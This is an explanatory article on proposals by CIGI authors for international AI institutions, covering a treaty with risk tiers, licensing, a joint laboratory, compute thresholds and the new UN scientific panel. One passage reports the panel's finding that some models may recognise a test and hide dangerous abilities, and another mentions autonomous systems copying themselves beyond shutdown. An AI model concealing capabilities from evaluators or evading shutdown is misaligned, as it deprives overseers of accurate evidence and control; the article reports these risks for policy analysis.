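# CIGI's analyses of international AI institutions

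## CIGI and the institutional models its authors draw on

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that studies global governance, meaning the treaties, organisations and looser arrangements through which states deal with shared problems. It first researched international relations and the world economy, and later added data, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 several of its authors have proposed new international bodies for AI, from a treaty with its own monitoring agency to a temporary institute funded by charitable foundations.

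Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, founded CIGI in 2001 with a gift of $20 million. His co-chief executive, Mike Lazaridis, gave another $10 million, and the Canadian government matched the total in 2003. CIGI names the governments of Canada and Ontario and Balsillie as its supporters in the opening notice of Harris and Deb (2024), *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. Ontario cut its contribution, about $3.2 million a year, in 2019. CIGI cut 32 jobs that year and the next, though it still held $175 million in assets. It had 50 staff in 2025, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Centre for International Governance Innovation*.

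### The Global AI Risks Initiative and the authors

Most of CIGI's work on severe AI risks comes from its Global AI Risks Initiative. CIGI created the programme to advance the international governance that such risks will require, and to win policy makers, researchers and civil society over to that work (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024). Part of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, which recommended $300,000 for it under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*). The 2024 proposal mentions biased algorithms and privacy breaches but emphasises extreme harm, and the one set of obligations it works out at length concerns weaponised AI and the loss of human control over AI systems.

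Duncan Cass-Beggs directs the Initiative. From 2016 to 2022 he led the strategic foresight unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. Foresight work largely involves asking what a government would need in some unlikely future, and his AI papers take the same approach. Stephen Clare, the other lead author of the 2024 proposal, and Zaheed Kara were then senior research associates at the Initiative, and Dawn Dimowo was its program manager. Matthew da Mota later worked there as senior research associate and program manager until October 2025, then moved to the Canadian SHIELD Institute, another policy organisation.

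David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb wrote their paper outside the Initiative. Harris is a CIGI senior fellow who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and once managed research at Meta on responsible AI and civic integrity, which covered election-related work. In 2024, Deb was managing director of responsible technology at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation and CIGI partner. Their paper asks foundations to pay for a new AI institution, so Deb was in effect addressing his own profession, philanthropy.

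CIGI endorses none of these proposals. Each publication carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of CIGI or its board. The publications do go through review, according to CIGI's *Publications* page, and Cass-Beggs and his co-authors call their recommendations preliminary. Some relevant pieces appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs urged Canada to found a new AI institute before its 2025 G7 presidency. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs commented on the government body that Canada then opened in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*.

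The Initiative was still active in 2026. Cass-Beggs spoke for it at the AI Impact Summit in February, and CIGI listed it among its research programmes in July. Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported him as saying at the summit that the world was least prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, and ASI means AI that far surpasses them.

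The Initiative's best-documented work of 2025 is a one-day workshop it ran in Ottawa on 26 March with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. It was for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 in a special report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. The participants considered five situations that might hold by 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In another, AI stays below human level but society becomes dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by two or more rivals, by one actor, or by nobody. The suggested response to all three is international cooperation.

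The sense of urgency had grown since the earlier paper. In 2024 Cass-Beggs and his co-authors wrote of a small possibility that AI posing global-scale risks would arrive within a few years. By 2026 Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought that AGI and ASI might be as little as one or two years away. They added that if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. CIGI's wider commentary that year often dealt with Canada's own position, with titles such as "Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It" (CIGI, *Sitemap*, 2026).

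### Why national law falls short

All of these authors hold that national law cannot contain the worst AI risks by itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that AI could harm people even in countries with excellent AI laws. A terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen, hackers might use it to disable critical infrastructure abroad, or a developer might lose control of an autonomous system that copies itself faster than anyone can shut it down. A few people in high-income countries now decide which of these risks everyone else will run, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider illegitimate whatever the outcome. They also expect states to gain by breaking a common rule that others keep, so they want agreements that outsiders can verify.

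Their case concerns sharing AI's benefits as well as managing its risks. They doubt that markets alone would spread the best AI tools widely, given that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. They want states to commit in advance to sharing the gains, reasoning that governments give up future wealth more readily than wealth they already hold.

Harris and Deb put more weight on companies' freedom to move. If one jurisdiction bans a product, the company can leave that market or set up elsewhere, and legislators who fear being blamed for stifling innovation hold back. Their main example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who threatened to pull the company's products out of Europe if the European Union's AI Act made developers disclose their use of copyrighted training material. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, treated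 the threat as a bluff, and Altman backed down.

Their case of Mistral, a French developer, supports the same point. Mistral fought the Act's rules for general-purpose models and largely lost. A few months later it announced a new model with Microsoft and kept the weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy) private. Harris and Deb answer that Mistral could still move to a more permissive country and keep publishing its weights, but it would lose the EU market. That loss would evidently be large. A small country can't threaten a comparable loss, though, and no single market, however large, can stop a scammer or an intelligence agency from downloading a model published elsewhere.

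Law also lags behind technology, which Harris and Deb call the "pacing problem". They point to the US Congress, which was designed to move slowly, and to the October 2023 White House executive order on AI, which they warned a later administration could easily reverse. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Treaties usually take longer than statutes, so the authors' own remedy has the same problem. To address this, Cass-Beggs and his co-authors propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and procedures first and leaves specific commitments to later protocols. Harris and Deb propose that foundations open an interim institution at once, before governments agree on a permanent one.

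### Two precedents: the IAEA and the IPCC

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful ends and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then measure the material, attach seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declared accounts. If the two do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions. The agency also publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which states mostly adopt by choice. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Altman, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits.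 The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. Nuclear power and AI both promise large civilian benefits along with a chance of catastrophe, and both depend on scarce inputs (enriched uranium and advanced chips) that inspectors might track. But inspectors can detect stolen uranium by weighing what remains, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place.

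The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to inform governments about the state of climate science. It has no inspectors, makes no rules and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policy makers line by line. This process makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but a full round of reports takes five to seven years. In 2023 governments had no comparable shared account of AI, and prominent researchers disagreed in public about how dangerous it was. That October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI panel modeled on the IPCC. If such a panel kept the IPCC's timetable,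 its reports would describe systems that were long out of use.

### From the 2023 typology to a list of functions

Proposals of this kind multiplied quickly in 2023, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) organized them. Its eleven authors came from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that a new body would have to oversee. They identified eight functions for international institutions. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. They grouped these functions into four model institutions, citing precedents for each and acknowledging a weakness in each.

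- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, as the IPCC does. It would have little settled science to draw on, and governments might politicise it.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Standards might fall behind the technology, and states would need a reason to join.
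- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to societies that lack it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. The same systems might serve harmful purposes once distributed.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power in one place, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN. It might struggle to get access to companies' models, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

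The scheme is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what Cass-Beggs and colleagues added a year later in the CIGI proposal. Their scientific commission and standards agency closely match the first two of its four institutions, and their joint laboratory combines parts of the other two. Ho and colleagues treated licences as one tool of monitoring, and none of their eight functions covers punishing a state that breaks the rules or settling disputes between states. The CIGI proposal has a body for each. It is also bolder on verification. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that every party commit to cooperating with it.

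It helps to distinguish seven functions, because a body that performs one well may be unfit for another. The IPCC only assesses evidence. The IAEA sets standards and verifies compliance but leaves enforcement to others. In the table below, "framework convention" refers to the proposal by Cass-Beggs and his co-authors, and "interim institution" refers to the one by Harris and Deb.

| Function | What it involves | CIGI proposal that assigns it |
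|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Judging how capable and how dangerous AI systems are, without making rules | Framework convention: commission |
| Setting standards | Writing common requirements for safety and security | Framework convention: agency. Interim institution: best practices and norms |
| Licensing | Giving a company permission to develop or use a particular kind of AI | Framework convention: national bodies that the agency accredits, or the agency itself where a country has none |
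| Verification | Checking that states and companies do what they agreed to do | Framework convention: agency |
| Enforcement | Responding to a breach, for example with sanctions | Framework convention: council, on the agency's advice |
| Joint research | Building and studying AI in a shared facility | Framework convention: joint laboratory |
| Settling disputes | Deciding legal conflicts between parties | Framework convention: adjudicator |

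The framework convention differs most from its precedents in licensing and joint research. Neither the IAEA nor the IPCC licenses private companies, and CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, whereas only the joint laboratory could develop AI above the limit for licensed companies. The closest parallel that Ho and colleagues mention is the Atomic Development Authority, an international body that the United States proposed after the Second World War to take charge of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority was never created.

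## The treaty-based agency and the bodies around it

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention with one broad objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity", and a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the member states. They leave most of the new institutions to later protocols because they expect states to agree faster on a first text that creates few bodies.

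The convention would aim to spread the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future through a process that represents everyone affected. The proposal outlines nine possible protocols, on subjects as varied as access to AI tools, military use and the possible emergence of sentient AI. States could negotiate each one separately, so a dispute over sharing AI profits need not delay the rest.

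The safety protocol comes first because weaponised AI or a loss of control could soon kill millions or even billions of people. Safety is also expected to divide governments less than money does. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to bind every country.

Members would forbid unacceptably dangerous AI wherever they have effective control, unless the international community had authorised it. They would enforce common standards on their own companies, including those that rent out computing power, and allow monitoring of AI facilities.

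### Four risk tiers

| Risk tier | Assessed global risk | What the protocol would permit |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone may develop and use the system, subject to whatever rules individual governments choose |
| Two | Manageable | Only licence holders may develop or use it, under common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory may develop and run it |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safety and control methods exist |

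A tier-two licence might require an outside safety evaluation and enough security to stop determined thieves from taking the model's weights. The proposal reserves tier three for one laboratory because companies or countries in a race tend to cut corners on safety, and a laboratory without rivals would have less reason to.

The scheme separates how much risk a society should accept from how much risk a particular model poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat the first as a political question and suggest that politicians look to aviation, medicines or nuclear power for guidance. They consider the second technical and leave it to the best available science, which they admit is in its infancy. They set no numerical boundaries between tiers. The only figure they quote comes from nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core must typically stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

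### What each body would do

The council would make the political decisions. It would receive recommendations from the agency, the joint laboratory and a scientific commission, then decide where the tiers begin and end, what the laboratory should work on, and how to respond to violations. It could also apply sanctions and amend the protocol. The proposal does not specify the council's member states or voting rules, although almost every other part of the design depends on them.

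The agency would turn the council's limits into working rules. It would use the commission's technical advice to write licensing standards for AI developers, users and providers of computing power, and a legal framework for who pays when AI causes damage. It would accredit national bodies to issue licences and carry out audits, and would itself monitor both governments and individual firms. If it found a violation, it would recommend a response to the member states. The proposal's short summary lists enforcement among the agency's tasks, but the detailed description gives the agency only the power to issue guidelines and recommendations.

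For each tier-three system, the joint laboratory would need the council's authorisation, on the agency's recommendation, and a case that the global benefits justified the risk. It would produce safety research and AI systems for shared purposes. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) cites two similar proposals from influential figures, the "Island model" of Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK AI Safety Institute, and a "CERN for AI" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported for the last years before AGI.

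The adjudicator would hear disputes between states and cases from countries whose own law did not cover the harm. It would apply existing international law and any new legal framework the council adopted. It could recommend remedies or penalties in its findings, but the council would decide on them.

Licensing and the laboratory's monopoly would make this system intervene in the economy much more than the IAEA does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member that accepts inspection develop civilian nuclear power, whereas tier three would bar companies and governments from a whole class of technology. The agency would have no stronger enforcement powers than the IAEA, but its recommendations would go to the treaty's own council rather than to the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes.

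Other CIGI authors who want global regulation have given much less detail. Araya and Ruiz-Soler, in *We Need a Global AI Strategy, What Role for Canada?*, call for independent oversight bodies that would work alongside existing multilateral organisations and have authority to assess and enforce global rules. They name no agency and propose no membership, budget or procedure. The closest example they give is the network of AI safety institutes announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, which they acknowledge has no regulatory power.

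### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train a new model, and expert estimates of the yearly chance that it would cause a global catastrophe range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the council has adopted the nuclear benchmark of 1 in 10,000 as the limit for licensed models and set a limit of 1 in 100 for the joint laboratory. The nuclear benchmark is real, but its use as a limit for AI and all the other numbers are invented.

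The developer applies to its national licensing body, and the commission supplies the range of estimates. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators' decisions to be "informed by the most conservative" estimates, which here means 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit, so the developer gets no licence. The most optimistic estimate is a tenth of the limit and would have allowed one. Even a plain average of the two, about 1 in 2,000, is five times the limit. "Informed by" leaves regulators some discretion, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would surely test it.

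The project could still go to the joint laboratory, since 1 in 1,000 is below the hypothetical limit of 1 in 100. The agency would decide whether to recommend it, and the council would weigh the risk against benefits such as new medicines. If the council agreed, the laboratory could train and run the model. The paper does not say whether the company would be paid for its designs or have any access to the result.

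If new tests later narrowed the range of risk estimates to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000, the worst estimate would be half the limit, and the national body could license the model. The authors count on this prospect to motivate developers to improve the science of risk evaluation.

If the company instead trained the model in secret, the agency's monitors would have to detect the training. The agency could then recommend that states cut off the company's computing power, and the council could impose sanctions. The company's home government might contest the sanctions before the adjudicator, whose recommendation would go back to the council.

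The nuclear benchmark is a poor fit for AI, however. Core damage is an accident inside one plant, and the building around the reactor may contain most of the radiation, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. A global AI catastrophe could kill millions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so the same probability should be treated as a far greater risk for AI. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths means 100 expected deaths a year from a single model. A limit on each model also would not cap the total risk. Ten models at the limit, with independent risks, would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

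### Two scenarios, and 2026

The paper tests its design against two opposite futures. In the first, AI advances slowly and researchers find good ways to control it. National governments could then handle most systems, with common rules on cybersecurity and on the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have little to do, and tier four would be empty. In the second, AI advances rapidly and nobody has a reliable way to control it. Regulators would have to stop licensed companies from building dangerous models and deny everyone else the computing power to do so. Many of the most advanced systems would be confined to the joint laboratory, which would itself refrain from training the most powerful ones.

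Conditions in 2026 look much more like the second. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figures measure the speed of progress more directly than the danger. METR also found that Anthropic, a leading developer, was building AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

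Reliable control has not kept pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Governments have none of the mechanisms that Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommended for this situation.

### Compute as a measure of risk

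Regulators like to measure computing power, or compute, because they can know the amount before training begins. In the worked example, the model did not yet exist, so nobody could test it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat compute as a proxy to use alongside tests of what a model can do. They also say that better algorithms might let many more people build dangerous systems.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a fixed limit at that level would have missed these models. It would also miss more models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given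 ability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so inspectors who have to estimate compute from outside may get it wrong too.

The commission could lower the limit each year, but it would need to know how efficient the companies' unpublished methods had become. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles tier four, with each company acting as its own council. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not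 reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could pose very different risks.

Compute would still be useful for enforcement. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so cutting off a violator's supply would hurt the violator even if the amount of compute were a poor measure of a particular model's danger.

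### Inspection without enforcement

Akash Wasil, a CIGI researcher when he wrote about the "IAEA for AI" idea, accepts that inspectors give governments information they can trust, but he has doubts about what happens next. In Iran, whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed the violation. UN sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal, under which Iran limited the programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which badly weakened the agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

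Wasil takes his Syrian example from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which is structured similarly to the IAEA. The organisation suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia supported Syria and blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation did not open an official investigation.

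A separate council would avoid the Security Council's veto only if its own rules gave no great power a veto, and the authors do not specify those rules. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to verify and enforce limits on AI. Wasil concludes more modestly that an agreement holding for 10, 30 or 50 years could still give a joint laboratory time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

Inspectors might also struggle to publish what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Companies would demand the same confidentiality from an international agency, and governments would also want to protect military secrets.

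### Slow treaties and a single laboratory

Framework conventions often take decades to produce firm duties. Villalobos and Maas, who discuss the CIGI proposal in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) and thank two of the proposal's authors for comments, cite the UN climate convention as an example. Its Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. States may also treat a vague duty as the most they have to do. The need for a framework convention can be a sign of political stalemate, which then slows the protocols too.

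The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the exception, because states concluded it less than three years after its parent convention. But a few chemical companies made most of the harmful gases and could switch to substitutes. Although a few companies also build the most advanced AI, they have no substitute to sell.

To limit delay, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start the safety protocol early with whichever states are ready. Villalobos and Maas would go further, putting firm obligations into the convention itself wherever states already agree and setting deadlines for negotiating the remaining protocols. They also want an institution that can verify compliance immediately. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead leave such institutions to the protocols so that states sign the convention sooner. At the pace METR reports, even Montreal's three years would span about ten doublings of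 the time horizon, which favours including verification in the convention.

If the joint laboratory worked as planned, whoever controlled it would control the most powerful AI in the world, with no competitor to act as a check. A state that dominated the council could steer its research, and a spy or rogue employee would know where to find the most advanced systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list concentration of power as a possible subject for a separate protocol, and they would restrict the laboratory to shared global priorities. This is the weakest of their answers to objections, because they do not explain what would hold the laboratory to those priorities or address the danger their own design creates.

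### Rivalry between the United States and China

The authors concede that geopolitical tension could make AI development more secretive and risk-tolerant, but argue that every state has an interest in avoiding disaster. They note that China and the United States signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and they also see common ground on keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight.

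Events in 2026 partly support them. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

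These steps are still far from a treaty with inspectors. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's closest parallel at the IAEA is the emergency centre, which passes on information during a nuclear accident, rather than the inspectorate. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. An agency that licensed American companies would be the strongest form of the regulation Trump rejected.

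That leaves the core group of willing states. Without the United States and China, the group would have little direct authority over the companies that build the most advanced models, but Villalobos and Maas suggest it could make access to members' markets, and to some of the benefits of AI, depend on meeting the treaty's standards. Companies in countries outside the treaty would then have a commercial reason to comply, if the group included economies large enough to matter to them.

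## Scientific panels, UN bodies and the interim institution

Under the CIGI safety protocol, a scientific commission would heavily influence whether a company could build a new AI system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have the commission rate how much global risk each type of system poses, revise the ratings as the technology and its safeguards change, and advise the council and the agency. It would draw on capability tests and on proxies such as computing power.

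The council would set the limits between tiers, so a new rating from the commission could change what companies may do. If the commission moved a type of system from "manageable" to "tolerable" risk, licensed companies would have to stop developing it, and only the joint laboratory could continue. Better safety methods could return it to "manageable". IPCC assessments have no comparable effect, since a higher estimate of warming does not require any power plant to close.

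The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which is much more like the IPCC than the commission. The idea came to the UN partly through an earlier group of advisers, who considered a stronger institution but decided against recommending one.

### The UN advisory body

António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. According to Harris and Deb, it had 38 members from every region of the world. Foundations helped pay for it, so it did not have to wait for money from member states.

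In their interim report that December, the members found no obvious single model for AI among existing international organisations. They set out seven functions that future institutions would have to perform:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what follows from it.
2. Make the rules of different countries compatible and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards for safety and risk management.
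4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote cooperation on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to binding norms.

Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 with seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an international agency, so nobody would perform the seventh function for the time being. They wrote that states might need to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

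Both groups of CIGI authors wrote before the final report appeared. Cass-Beggs and colleagues called the UN's work encouraging but insufficient for a future in which AI transforms the world quickly. They said governments had no consistent safety standards and no way to monitor or enforce them everywhere. Governments also lacked an adequate way to share AI's benefits and a legitimate process for deciding whether to build systems far more capable than people. The final report partly addresses the last two problems with its fund and policy dialogue, but it offers no way to detect or stop the development of an unacceptably dangerous system.

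Much of this disagreement is about timing. The advisory body would wait for the danger to grow before asking states to consider an agency. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the institutions in place beforehand, partly because governments that face a sudden AI crisis might adopt ill-considered measures. The advisory body's caution is defensible, since Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that much of the technology for monitoring computing power and testing for dangerous abilities still needs research. But a treaty agency would probably take years to negotiate, so it may well come too late if negotiations can't start until the evidence is clear.

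Harris and Deb objected to the UN's pace more than to its aims. UN officials had told them by email that a small team would start the work and grow into a full AI office by the end of 2025, a timetable Harris and Deb called "woefully inadequate". As evidence of harm already happening, they cited the thousands of child abuse images that researchers had found in the training data of one version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and at least 34 online tools for "undressing" people in photographs.

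### The UN scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN member states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, and in February 2026 appointed 40 experts for three years. They first met in March. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

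The panel quickly produced its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out on 1 July after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may recognise a test and could then hide dangerous abilities.

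The panel describes a resulting "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Cass-Beggs and colleagues made a similar case for building institutions early, although the panel does not draw that conclusion. Bengio was blunter in the press release, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

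Much of the assessment concerns inequality between countries. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and the rest of the world shared the remaining 10 percent. Companies produced 91 percent of that year's notable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

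The panel reached no firm conclusion on several important questions, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but found little evidence of how well they work.

Specialists will have known most of this already, but it is new for experts from the United States, China, Russia, India and 33 other countries to put their names to one account of it. The members affirm a broad consensus and need not endorse every point.

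The panel's account also began to go out of date immediately. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*. At METR's rate, task length would double almost three times between the two reports. The panel has begun to publish shorter thematic briefs, which can cover some of the developments in between.

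The UN's scientific panel makes no recommendations, but its choice of words can still influence policy. It defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train them. Earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union made the role of those people clearer, and governments that copy the UN's wording may find it harder to hold developers responsible. The criticism of the definition is fair, but as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's discussion of AI and public information names decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm.

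### The Global Dialogue

The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The panel presented its findings on the first day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities.

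The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary of the two days in September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, including that AI holds great promise for development if countries gain the capacity to shape it as well as access to it. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These points match the panel's findings on inequality. The co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. In other words, there was no agreement on what kind of body, if any, should come next.

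Outside groups had wanted more from the Dialogue. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed six products for the first two Dialogues, including a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI and a mechanism for making national rules compatible. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that adds to chemical or biological threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also wanted to prohibit AI that uses lethal force. The Dialogue is the wrong place to seek a ban on military systems, because the resolution limits both it and the panel to non-military matters.

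The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the result will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pulls any text towards what the most reluctant government will accept. The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this as the central tension in the process. The CIGI safety protocol would avoid this tension at first by starting with a core group of states.

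### Could the panel become the commission?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues say existing bodies could take on the roles in their protocol. The UN panel is therefore an obvious candidate to serve as the commission, though its mandate would have to change a great deal.

| | Commission in the CIGI proposal | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Risk ratings for types of AI system | Annual summary of existing research |
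| Updates | Ongoing | Yearly, with occasional briefs |
| Advice | Technical recommendations to the council and agency | Findings relevant to policy, but no prescriptions |
| Consequence | A system may face tighter or looser restrictions | No state or company has to do anything |
| Weapons | Covers the weaponisation of AI | Excludes military uses |

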